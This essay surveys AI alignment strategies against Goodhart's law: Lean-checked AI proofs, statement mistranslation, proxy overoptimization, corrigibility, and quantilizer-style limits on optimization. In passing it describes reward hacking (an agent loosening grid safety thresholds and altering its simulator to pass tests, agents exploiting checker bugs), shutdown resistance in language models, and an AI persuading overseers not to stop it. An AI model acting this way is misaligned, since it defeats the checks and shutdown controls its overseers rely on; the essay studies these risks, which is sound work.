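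In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used Lean to check an AI refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which dates from 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

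*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's method. Ignoring constants and a smaller factor, the method takes 2 to the power of n · log log n / √(log n) steps. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) approaches zero and eventually drops below any fixed positive c, so the hypothesis is false.

Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens (fragments of words) in finding its version. If a reward model had judged such a long search, its approval would deserve suspicion, because the search might have found one of the reward model's errors. Acceptance by Lean's kernel means the same thing however long the search was.

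This depends on the kernel having no bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless asked to.

Lean's developers responded by encouraging independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mathematicians used it in November to check an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody can prove the same of a reward model, because "bad answer" has no formal definition.

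### What the statement leaves out

The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) calls this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show several kinds of mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning, but none of them rescues the hypothesis.

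- OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slower method than its paper describes, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that either version contradicts the hypothesis.
- Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical model of a computer, while the papers use a model of an ordinary one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed this out on the day of the announcement and had machine-checked results connecting the two within two weeks.
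- Somebody still has to compare Lean's definition of the hypothesis with the textbook's. Toledo's notes call this match "a reading, not a theorem".

Reading the statement is much easier than checking the whole proof. Anthropic kept the file containing its statement short so that people could read it, and a volunteer has read both companies' statements by hand. But someone who reads a statement correctly can still be surprised if they wanted something else from it. The proof settles the hypothesis, which was about how the time grows, but someone hoping for a faster program would need a different theorem. If the hidden constants were 1, the version that OpenAI checked in Lean would beat trying every setting only when the number of switches has nearly 20,000 digits.

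Other statements take longer to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The post also examines a large release of mathematics by OpenAI, in which 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

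One way to avoid trusting a prover's wording is to fix the statement before the search begins. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a case where this helped. The proof runs to about 17 million lines and has no version for human readers, but Lean's users needed only a day to certify that it proves the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which human experts check carefully.

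### Which mistakes get through?

Failed proof attempts can expose a misstatement. Xena gives the example of a plausible Lean version of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false and nobody can prove it. Proof attempts won't expose a misstatement that makes a theorem *easier*. If the same system writes both the statement and the proof, and its only reward is the kernel's acceptance, the search will favour easy misstatements, which would be an ordinary Goodhart failure even with a perfect kernel.

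Something similar happens when a system optimizes only for whether statements *compile*, meaning that Lean accepts them as well-formed. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

| GPT-5.2, without other tools | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
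|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Could correct its work using Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The error messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, so optimizing this proxy was well worth it. But the judges also rejected a larger share of the translations that compiled, up from 17 to 37 percent. With all its tools, the system compiled 87.2 percent of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7 percent. Human reviewers agreed with most of the rejections, and at least 27 percent of the translations that compiled did not state the original theorem.

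Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for about 95 percent of the statements in one attempt. A judge rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review by AI models attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors, or about 1 percent of all the translations that compiled. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted and the review misses about one error in six. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Still, mistranslation seems to become less common as models improve, at least for textbook mathematics.

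This doesn't mean that anyone can automate the check completely. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But as Wentworth pointed out about that problem, people can still settle many particular cases.

Their main example concerns a different goal. OpenAI's Lean proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time establishes the theorem, but at several points takes a different route from the written paper. For example, one estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean version. Lean is an exact target for checking whether the theorem is true, but only a proxy for checking whether the written argument is sound. Bastounis and colleagues show a chatbot turning a faulty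 written proof into a correct Lean proof of the same fact.

### Software tests and undefined goals

Software tests are a weaker target than proofs because they have a second gap, between passing the tests and being correct. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up for training coding agents, in which hidden tests fail on the original program and pass once someone has fixed it. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. A million tests cover only one in 18 trillion of them, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on almost all inputs.

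A proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, so requiring one removes the reward for satisfying only the tested cases. The specification may still not say what the users want. If it doesn't, an agent under strong optimization pressure would look for programs that meet it in unwanted ways, as the factory did with its nails.

The remaining step was manageable for the Exponential Time Hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed on a definition in 1999, and by Anthropic's count more than 800 papers had built on it or on a stronger version. A reader of the Lean file therefore knows what to compare it with. Nobody has a comparable definition of good medical advice, let alone of human values. The medical criteria Mahmoud and colleagues used were an attempt at one, but they were incomplete, and even a perfect checker would have rewarded answers for meeting them.

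Proof checkers are good evidence that an exact target survives heavy optimization, but they don't show that people can find an exact target for a vague goal. They can help with any part of a goal that already has a definition, such as a rule that a program never writes to another program's memory. For the rest, someone has to judge whether the formula matches what people meant, which is hard even when the meaning is fairly clear. In one of Zhang's audits, three reviewers checked Lean translations of textbook theorems, and any two reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91 percent of cases.

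## Which strategy do researchers think is feasible?

Wentworth hopes to find an exact definition of what people want from a powerful AI, or of something smaller that would be enough. Maier and colleagues think this is hopeless and want to limit optimization instead. Other researchers doubt that either plan works in its current form, and some think alignment needs neither.

### Messy, or just not understood yet?

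Wentworth bases his optimism on history. Temperature, force, pressure, electric charge, probability and causality all began as vague intuitions, and people eventually found mathematical versions that hold up far outside the cases that suggested them. As a student of systems biology, Wentworth argued to an adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because living things were too messy, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. In his view, any concept looks messy to people who have not yet found its true name, so messiness is little evidence that no true name exists.

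Better evidence would be that many clever people had searched hard, with strong incentives, and failed. Wentworth thinks such evidence is scarce because few people know how to search. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he says the skill is so rare that most people never encounter it firsthand. This makes his position hard to test. One reader complained that Wentworth could blame any failure on a poor choice of concepts, and his list of examples contains only successes.

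Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts on Goodhart's law, doubted that human values would be like temperature. He counts some of his intuitions as real values and others as biases, and the way he sorts them is very messy. Wentworth replied that the line between values and biases would look messy to anyone who hadn't found the right concept.

Wentworth also made a bolder argument, which he admitted was more debatable, that the world itself is never messy in the sense that matters. He argued that whatever is not simple structure is noise, which has a simple theory of its own. For example, suppose the flap of any butterfly's wings could change a hurricane's course. With billions of butterflies, someone who misses a few dozen flaps learns practically nothing about the hurricane's course from measuring all the others, so a forecaster can treat the flaps as random noise.

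Steiner answered that organisms, unlike hurricanes, have many small parts that do important local jobs and can't be treated as noise. He put the disagreement in terms of compressing a file from a billion bits to 100 million. Wentworth expects a few neat patterns to account for most of the compression, with noise left over. Steiner thought that much of the 100 million bits might instead be large, interlocking programs, in which changing a few bits changes the whole result. Wentworth replied that a file that can't be compressed further is, by definition, random bits.

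That is true, but random bits can matter. A safe's combination has no pattern, yet someone who ignores it as noise can't open the safe. If human values contain many details like that, a simple formula would leave them out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, strong optimization pushes whatever the formula leaves out to its minimum.

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who works on the safety of brain-like AI, sided with Steiner in 2022. Byrnes described his own preferences as the product of his genes and about 38 years of experience. The phrase "Steve's preferences right now" is enough to point to them, but they contradict each other, other people can manipulate them, and they might concern things that don't exist, such as ghosts. An AI can't just maximize them, so somebody has to decide what it should do instead, and that decision rests on the same preferences. An AI that follows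 what Byrnes wants now inherits the contradictions, while one that aims for what he will endorse afterwards has a reason to brainwash him.

Another reader suggested scoring each course of action by the person's approval before or after it, whichever is lower, and considering only a limited number of courses. The reader conceded that a series of reasonable-looking steps could still turn someone into a very different person who approved of them all. Byrnes suspected that this rule would also be messy once someone worked out the details.

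Maier and colleagues reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Experiments show that people's choices systematically violate the axioms that guarantee a consistent utility function, and cultures differ in how they interpret even widely shared ideals such as truthfulness. Maier and colleagues infer that any approach based purely on maximization must eventually fail. This inference is too strong to use against Wentworth, because some of the names he wants, such as "optimizer" and "goal", do not require people's preferences to be consistent.

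### Is corrigibility easier to define?

If human values are too messy to define, a smaller goal might be enough for an AI. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than the whole of morality and restates five conditions for it from earlier work, the first being that the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he described this as a high-risk fallback in case people keep racing to build superintelligence, a race he would much rather stop.

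In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that corrigibility has no true name either, or none that would help in practice. An exact rule might forbid an AI from disabling its shutdown button, but an AI that wants to stay on could also persuade the person not to press it. Forbidding that requires distinguishing manipulation from advice, and Byrnes thinks people make this distinction using a mistaken picture of the mind.

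Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the act back to Bob's free will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own, but even someone's deepest wishes depend on biology, circumstances and other people. The better an AI can predict people, the less sense it will make to the AI to ask whether a decision was "really" theirs. The concept of manipulation could therefore fail in the systems that most need it.

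Byrnes reviews several ways to draw the line without relying on free will, and finds a problem with each.

| Proposed rule for the AI | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Leave people's wishes as they would be if the AI did nothing | Even telling people true facts can change what they want |
| Move people towards what they would conclude after ideal reflection | Reflection may have no definite result, and he has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to want this |
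| Give people information without caring what they conclude | An AI can't explain something difficult unless it cares whether the listener understands |
| Keep the AI's overall impact small | Good advice can have as much impact as manipulation |
| Learn which kinds of influence people accept | The AI could gradually change what they accept |

The first rule comes from Harms, who offered it as a stopgap and acknowledged it would discourage harmless conversation. After Harms replied, Byrnes said he might have overstated the objection. The third objection matters most to Byrnes because he wants AI to work out difficult truths, especially about alignment, and teach them to people. A good teacher notices confusion and plans how to clear it up, which means optimizing the student's beliefs.

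Wentworth replied that corrigibility probably does have a true name. A mind solves hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could get further by taking over the other parts, the mind would never finish anything complicated. Any capable mind must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and perhaps all such minds arrive at the same one. Wentworth called this argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it does not show what the method is.

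Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. In his example, someone who wants to dry a wool sweater in time for an evening out avoids the hottest setting, which would shrink it, because the wish to look nice stays in the back of their mind. Wentworth answered that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget the reason for it. Byrnes agreed, but said they notice the failure later and learn from it.

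Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the result may not carry over to people. A mind's main goal determines what each subgoal should be, so it is clear what counts as tampering. This is less clear for people, who work out what they want as they go along, partly by talking to others. Byrnes similarly contrasts people with an AI that wants paperclips, which already knows what it wants and can treat any change to its goal as a loss.

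Two replies offer something short of a true name. Demski prefers to ask whether a person would regard a change of mind as *legitimate*. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Byrnes found this more helpful than "manipulation", but pointed out that it describes a complicated set of human wishes without defining them. Another reader agreed that the problem has no exact solution but thought human judgement could draw the line well enough for people to like the resulting future. This is Byrnes's last rule, and it depends on whether people's judgement would hold steady while an AI was influencing it.

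### The 2026 dispute over agent foundations

*Agent foundations* is the study of the concepts that Wentworth wants to name, such as goal, agent and optimization. A LessWrong post in June 2026 argued that the field's critics and defenders should stop compromising on "more empirical grounding". It reasoned that if future textbooks will contain a self-contained set of concepts and proofs about agency, experiments are unnecessary, and if they won't, the field has no subject. Another post that month said that none of the field's progress had made its goal feel closer. It noted that nobody had shown the goal to be unreachable and proposed looking for a proof, since the attempt would either end the field or reveal new directions.

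Critics of this theoretical work mainly object that it lacks feedback. Researchers who test a method on real systems eventually find out if it doesn't work, but those who prove theorems about idealized agents can work for years without learning that the theorems are the wrong ones. A reply in *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* is that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, so researchers have to rely on theory. That is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that researchers will find one in time.

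The theory of computation is an encouraging precedent. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair points out that once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking the definition against the world again. But Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory, even though doing so takes only thought in principle, because people need some experience of the world first.

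Shannon developed information theory, the source of Wentworth's favourite example, while working as a mathematician at a telephone company. This precedent supports the compromise that the June post rejects, because experience can help people find a definition even if proofs take over afterwards. If agent foundations follows the same path, its researchers may need to spend more time with trained models before they find the right definitions, though experience with today's models may be the wrong kind.

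### Does alignment need a perfect target?

One reader of Wentworth's post objected to choosing between alignment that happens by default and alignment that requires "true names", or exact definitions. The reader argued that the answer depends on how strong human oversight must be before a trained system does what its overseers intend, which is unknown. If weak oversight is enough, simple methods work. If oversight must be moderately strong, better versions of current methods may work. Exact definitions are needed only if it must be extremely strong.

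Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic, but he doesn't demand an exact target either. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he asks only for an AI that can do some important piece of engineering without killing practically everyone, not for "provable" alignment or a perfect match to human values. He thinks current methods are not on course to meet even this standard. A contributor to *the only thing which actually matters here is foom vs no foom*, a discussion of whether AI will improve itself explosively, is more hopeful. This person doubts that a perfect pointer to human values exists but expects training to produce one good enough that an AI will be useful and accept correction. They concede that suddenly making such an AI far more powerful could go badly.

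In a 2022 post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that alignment doesn't require "robust grading", a score that stays accurate however hard an agent searches for plans that score well. The cases for perfecting the target and for limiting optimization often rest on the premise that it does. Turner argued that an agent needs such a score only if its goal is to get high scores. Someone who cares about a friend thinks of a few kind things to do and picks one, rather than searching every possible action for the one that would make them feel most like a good friend. If they suspected that a plan only seemed kind, they would drop it, because they want to help their friend rather than rate the plan highly.

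Turner's view plausibly explains how people can act well with imperfect values, and it could explain why trained systems might too. It is less helpful for training those systems. The language models in Gao's experiments were too weak to fool the reward model on purpose, but training still pushed them towards answers that the reward model overrated. So developers who train hard against a score need that score to stay reliable during training, even if the finished agent never tries to exploit any score. Turner's view also depends on training producing an agent that cares about the right things.

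### Can anyone set a limit without knowing the breaking point?

Maier and colleagues argue for limiting optimization because of two gaps, one between what developers want and the objective they write down, and another between that objective and what the trained model does. They divide the second gap into three errors.

- *Approximation error* arises because a network of finite size cannot represent the ideal solution.
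- *Estimation error* arises because the model learns from a finite sample of the world. For example, a model that has mostly seen insects on leaves may fail to recognize one on a different background.
- *Optimization error* arises because training stops before it finds the best solution available.

All three are above zero in practice, so a trained model won't fully satisfy even a perfect objective. Maier and colleagues conclude that optimization needs a limit. They suggest either stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain point.

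Stopping early increases the optimization error and restricting capacity increases the approximation error, so both remedies leave the model further short of its objective. That can still be worthwhile, because such a model may do less harm than one that exploits the objective's flaws. But restricting capacity can backfire. In one experiment on overoptimization, smaller models relied more on crude features such as answer length.

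Placing the safety margin is harder, because Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A rough idea of where it lies may be enough, though. Suppose the true score follows the curve Gao's group fitted to best-of-n selection, and the developers know only that the peak lies between 1 and 9 nats of KL divergence. The table gives the share of the best possible gain they would get.

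| Stop at | Peak at 1 nat | Peak at 4 nats | Peak at 9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 100% | 75% | 56% |
| 2.25 nats | 75% | 94% | 75% |
| 4 nats | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| 9 nats | −300% | 75% | 100% |

Stopping at 2.25 nats secures at least three-quarters of the possible gain wherever the peak is. Stopping far too early loses less than half of the gain, while stopping far too late leaves the model much worse than it was before optimization. A developer who can't locate the peak should therefore stop towards the low end of the range.

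Maier and colleagues could reply that this works only when the curve is smooth and the failure can be repaired. They expect a general-purpose system under strong optimization to acquire goals such as staying in operation and keeping its capabilities, and to resist control. If such a system escapes control, developers don't get another chance to stop earlier, and past experiments don't show how capable a system must be to escape. So developers can set a sensible limit for failures that people have already measured in similar systems, but for failures that have never happened, the only known way to set one is to stay close to systems already known to be safe.

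Gordon Worley, writing on LessWrong, doubts that limiting optimization can work. He thinks milder optimization only weakens the optimizer's curse, and he does not expect it to help without a finite bound on how far the results can stray. He also doubts that a system could do much better than picking at random without strong optimization. He is skeptical of exact targets too, because people only have observations of what they care about. He suspects that people may only be able to rule out dangerous plans, without ever being sure that a remaining plan is safe.

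The curse can do harm even when nobody is disappointed. One reader asked why it should matter, since a machine that only compared options, without estimating how good they are, would never be disappointed but would make the same choices as one that overestimated them. In the earlier example of ten actions, however, those choices are bad nine times in ten.

Quantilization can meet Worley's demand for a finite bound. For a fixed fraction q, the bound on hidden harm stays the same no matter how many options the system considers or how clever they are, provided that hidden effects are only losses and someone can estimate the average harm of ordinary behaviour. Worley's worry about random choice is also overstated. With the earlier proxy that had one fault in a thousand, choosing from the top 1 percent gave an average true value of 2.43, compared with 0 for a random choice.

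### Stopping when things get worse

Developers could watch the results instead of fixing a limit in advance, an approach Neth calls "chill optimization". They would optimize the best proxy they have, stop when the true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They would only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, without having to measure it.

Neth's example of happiness and beauty starts with 3 units of each. Stopping the optimizer as soon as the true value began to fall would achieve about nine-tenths of the possible improvement. Someone who noticed the fall only after beauty had dropped to 2 would have gained nothing, and anyone slower would end up worse off than at the start.

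Delays like this are likely, because harm often takes time to appear and a decline can have other causes. If a city's schools get worse, for example, the cause may be the new exam targets or a recession. Neth also thinks that laws or institutions may keep people optimizing after they notice a problem.

Neth finds the alternatives no better. Making an AI's preferences consistent does not help, since a perfectly consistent AI could still kill everyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a designer can reach the best state by repeatedly changing the proxy so it always includes the features whose changes matter most and least to the true value, while holding the other features constant. This requires measuring how much each feature matters in every state, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

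For AI, stopping means switching the system off, which Neth considers arguably more tractable than constructing the best proxy for every state. That comparison seems right, because "off" is much easier to define than "good". But Neth notes that current language models have shown some resistance to shutdown in tests, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Maier and colleagues expect the resistance to grow with optimization, because a system that people can switch off gets less done. Byrnes's difficulty also applies here, since an AI could avoid shutdown by persuading its overseers not to press the button. A shutdown plan therefore works best for a system too weak to defeat it, and people would have to stop building stronger systems before they saw evidence that the plan had failed.

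### What limits cost, and who would accept them

Even a limit that works is of little use if the limited system can't do what people need. Carey left open whether quantilization could handle an important task. Doing the task slightly better than people already do would have to be enough. People would have to convey everything that matters through the proxy or their demonstrations, and the system must not make rare, unnoticed benefits rarer. The proxy would also have to rise steeply enough among ordinary actions to make selection worthwhile. Carey thought only experiments could show whether such a task exists. Quantilizers did well in his own tests, but those used games and simulated robots, so they don't settle the question.

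For open-ended tasks, Carey regarded pure imitation of people as safe in theory, but it would produce a system that thinks faster than people but no better. Narrow systems might avoid this trade-off. One forum commenter imagined a model that knows only about proteins and helps scientists understand the brain well enough to enhance human intelligence, but doubted that anyone could do this with current knowledge.

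A developer who accepts a limit may also lose to a competitor who doesn't. Maier and colleagues note that leading AI companies are pursuing more autonomous systems for their economic, scientific and military potential. The paper describes two ways to apply a limit but does not identify who would enforce it.

Whether a company loses customers by limiting optimization depends on what those customers can see. Suppose two companies use the proxy with one fault in a thousand, and one chooses from the top 1 percent of options while the other chooses from the top 0.1 percent. The first company's choices average about 12 on the proxy and 2.43 in true value, while the second's average about 100 on the proxy and 0 in true value. Customers who see only proxy scores will choose the second company, and those who experience the true value will choose the first. This may be why chatbot developers already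 limit optimization voluntarily, since users can recognize the bad answers that an over-optimized chatbot writes.

The market doesn't provide this protection when buyers can't recognize the damage or when it falls on other people. Loss of control is the extreme case, because a company that skips the safety margin gets all of the extra sales but bears only a small part of the risk. Limits that guard against it probably require rules that bind every competitor.

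Finding an exact target may take years, and a company that waits for one could fall behind. But the target has to be found only once, while a limit reduces what a system can do every time anyone uses it. Anyone can now use mutual information for free, including companies that would never have paid for the research. An exact target for an AI's goals would be just as easy to share, and companies would have less reason to avoid it than a limit, because it would let them optimize as hard as they liked.

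## Can the two strategies be combined?

The two strategies complement each other, because a better target makes it safe to loosen the limit on optimization. The table gives the average true value of the selected options if developers reduce the proxy's fault rate from one in a thousand to one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

| Faulty options | Keep the top 1% | Keep the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.43 | 0 |
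| 1 in 10,000 | 2.64 | 3.06 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.66 | 3.34 |

Improving the target while keeping the top 1 percent gains little, and tightening selection to the top 0.1 percent without improving the target loses everything. Doing both raises the average from 2.43 to 3.06. With one fault in 100,000, selection can tighten to the top 0.01 percent, which averages 3.59. The quantilizer's bound on hidden harm, k/q, implies the same tradeoff. If k and q both fall tenfold, the bound doesn't change, so each halving of the average error allows one more bit of selection.

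### Why a better target still needs a limit

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if developers improve the target and then drop the limit. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1 to people. Training guarantees that the AI's values match people's in all but a small fraction of the states. If no state is worth a full 1 to people, a single mismatch can allow a catastrophe, because the AI might value the worst state at 1, above every other state, and would bring it about under unlimited optimization.

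One example is a railway junction with two switches and two trains. The setting that sends both trains straight is worth 0.9, the two settings that turn one train are worth 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that turns both causes a crash and is worth 0. An AI that values the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1 is right about three-quarters of the settings, but it chooses the crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and an AI could be wrong about only one of them and still choose a crash.

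Limiting optimization changes this. One of the optimizers in the model multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·U), where k is the optimization pressure, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose the starting behaviour causes a crash one time in 1,000 and chooses the other three settings equally often. The average true value is then as follows.

| Pressure (k) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
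|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average V | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

If the base distribution sets the switches at random, a quarter of the settings crash, and average V falls as soon as optimization begins. So the limit helps only when the base distribution is reasonably safe.

Cross and colleagues also model a continuous world, where no test of this kind is strict enough to exclude every catastrophic set of values. These results show what could pass a test, but not how likely training is to produce such an AI. An AI that misjudges one state in a million may well misjudge a harmless one, but a developer who can't tell which state it is has a reason to keep the limit on optimization.

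### Setting the limit from the target's measured reliability

If the right limit on optimization depends on the quality of the target, developers could measure that quality and use it to calculate the limit. Jeremy Gillen proposed a four-step method for doing this in January 2023, in a project that Wentworth mentored.

1. Collect examples of people doing a task well and badly, with ratings of the results, and train a model on them. For each plan, the model gives a probability distribution φ over the plan's true value, which lies between 0 and 1.
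2. Keep some of the ratings out of training and use them to measure how well φ predicts the true value of ordinary plans. This gives a number B such that the average of −log φ(V) over ordinary plans is at most B. A low B means that φ usually gives the true value a high probability.
3. Work out how much worse φ could be on the plans that the agent selects.
4. Choose the selection rule whose worst case is best, counting every assignment of true values that the third step allows.

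The third step reuses the quantilizer bound, with φ's prediction error as the hidden cost. If no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, then

average of −log φ(V) over selected plans + C ≤ (B + C)/q

where C is a constant that keeps the cost from going below zero.

For example, suppose φ gives every plan a bell curve with a spread of 0.1, and the ratings kept out of training confirm that errors are typically that size. Then B + C is ½, and by the formula the typical (root-mean-square) error among selected plans is at most 0.1/√q. This limit is 0.2 at q = 25 percent, but at 1 percent it is 1, the whole scale, so the guarantee is useless. If the errors were ten times smaller, the limit at 1 percent would be 0.1.

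The fourth step of this method sets q automatically. Stricter selection raises the estimated value of the chosen plans but allows larger errors, and this step finds the best balance between the two. The result is often a quantilizer. Sometimes it also discards plans at the very top of the ranking, where φ is too uncertain to justify their high scores.

Taylor had already shown that the best rule is always a quantilizer if the designers know only the average size of the error, k. When U follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best settings are as follows.

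| Average error on ordinary plans (k) | Best q | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.72 |

Gillen's proposal is attractive because people only have to judge ordinary plans, which is much easier than judging the strange ones a strong optimizer might find. But they may have to judge many of them. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one plan in 10,000 is faulty, they need about 30,000 checks with no faults, and each tenfold reduction in that rate takes ten times as many checks. Theory can supply a bound without extra checks, but such bounds tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit-recognition program's error to about 16 percent when the true figure is about 1.8 percent. A loose bound is safe, but it makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

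Gillen tested the method only on toy examples, and knew of no fast way to do the calculation for a language model. Readers raised several other problems:

- The bound weakens when an agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Gillen's answer is to choose each step in light of the earlier ones, so that the bound still applies to the whole plan. One reader doubted that many plans can be divided up this way without approximation.
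- Almost any way of restraining an agent is the best response to *some* worst case, so a proof that a method is optimal means little unless the worst case is the right one. Gillen agreed, and thought that this one was right because it covers exactly the errors that selection exploits.
- Developers will always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, and may notice that they have gone too far only afterwards. Gillen hoped that they would be less tempted to change a calculated q than an arbitrary one.

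The temptation seems the hardest of these problems to fix, because a developer who wants a smaller q can also get one by measuring B carelessly.

Gillen keeps φ fixed while the agent is in use. This avoids the danger in Arbital's example of an AI that studies brains until it is certain about a wrong definition of human values. But Arbital's article also describes the opposite danger, an AI whose uncertainty can never shrink. Such an AI learns nothing from people's reactions, so it has no reason to respond when they shout "stop". An AI with very cautious estimates might also never act, and its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that look safe. Gillen's agent is less exposed to this last problem because it can always fall back on ordinary behaviour, but people would need to interrupt it, retrain φ and measure B again.

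A team that continued this work later in 2023 concluded that an agent with ideal beliefs about V would not need to limit its optimization, because maximizing would already account for every likely error. Real agents have only estimates of those beliefs. The team doubted that also estimating the errors in these estimates would help, because each new layer of estimates is another proxy that a search can exploit.

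### Limiting the search for a better target

Demski has tried to limit those layers too. A quantilizer needs a base distribution in which the proxy is usually right, and people may not know one. The AI could learn one from human feedback, but learning is itself a search, and that search could settle on a distribution that only looks safe. In 2018 Demski suggested quantilizing this search as well. That requires a second base distribution, for choosing among base distributions, then a third, and so on.

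To keep the number of layers manageable, the AI would learn a single concept of what counts as suspicious and apply it at every layer. It would start by barely optimizing and mostly asking people questions, then optimize harder as their answers settled the most important doubts. Demski called the proposal very loose and saw the human feedback as its weakest point. People can judge a single plan, but to judge a distribution of plans they would have to look at both typical and atypical ones and check that the program behind the distribution has no goal of its own.

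*Recursive Quantilizers II* turns this into a procedure for choosing a system that answers questions.

1. People supply a fairly safe distribution of such systems and a rule for scoring them.
2. The procedure quantilizes, which gives a better distribution of systems.
3. It draws two systems from that distribution, asks one for a better scoring rule and the other for a safer distribution, and quantilizes again.
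4. It repeats the third step until another round changes nothing.

No system scores itself. The first round of training takes human feedback literally, and later rounds can interpret it more sensibly, for example by recognizing that someone clicked the wrong button.

However, risk builds up with each round. If a catastrophic choice has probability c in the safe distribution, one round of quantilizing can raise it to c/q. With c at one in a million and q at 10 percent, the probability can reach one in 100,000 after one round and certainty after six. The guarantee holds only if each round makes the next one's starting point much safer. One suggested fix is to require every new system to halve the chance of catastrophe, which would keep the total over all rounds to at most 2c/q, or one in 50,000 in this example. But the earlier systems would have to judge whether the chance had halved, and one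 mistake could undermine the guarantee for every later round.

Demski also worries that good systems are rarer than bad ones. If a random system is more likely to be coherent and harmful than coherent and good, then c is larger than the q needed to find a good one, and the bound is useless. Searching only small changes to an already trusted system would help, provided "small" excludes changes such as reversing the system's goal. Demski ends up doubting that quantilizers are the right starting point.

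In the discussion, a reader preferred to give up on a method that works at every level of ability. The AI would instead act freely only in situations on an approved list and otherwise fall back on a safe default. People would add to the list as they learned more. This is a less ambitious way to loosen the limit as the target improves, and people would have to judge only situations.

### Changing the proxy when it fails

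People can also improve the target while the optimizer is running. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer can rule out each such failure after noticing it, but nobody can list them all in advance. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the target continuously. The designer could comment on the agent's actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

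Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule for changing the proxy can bring V close to its maximum of 20 in their recommendation system. Suppose revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being are at 8, 5, 3 and 1.4, so V is 17.4. The designers calculate how much V would rise if slightly more of the budget went to each feature. The gain is largest for well-being and smallest for revenue, so the next proxy is revenue plus well-being, with the other two features held constant. Optimizing it moves budget from revenue to well-being until both reach about 5.7, which raises V to 19.5. Optimizing the next proxy, revenue plus diversity, raises V to 19.9, and another change of proxy brings it to 19.97.

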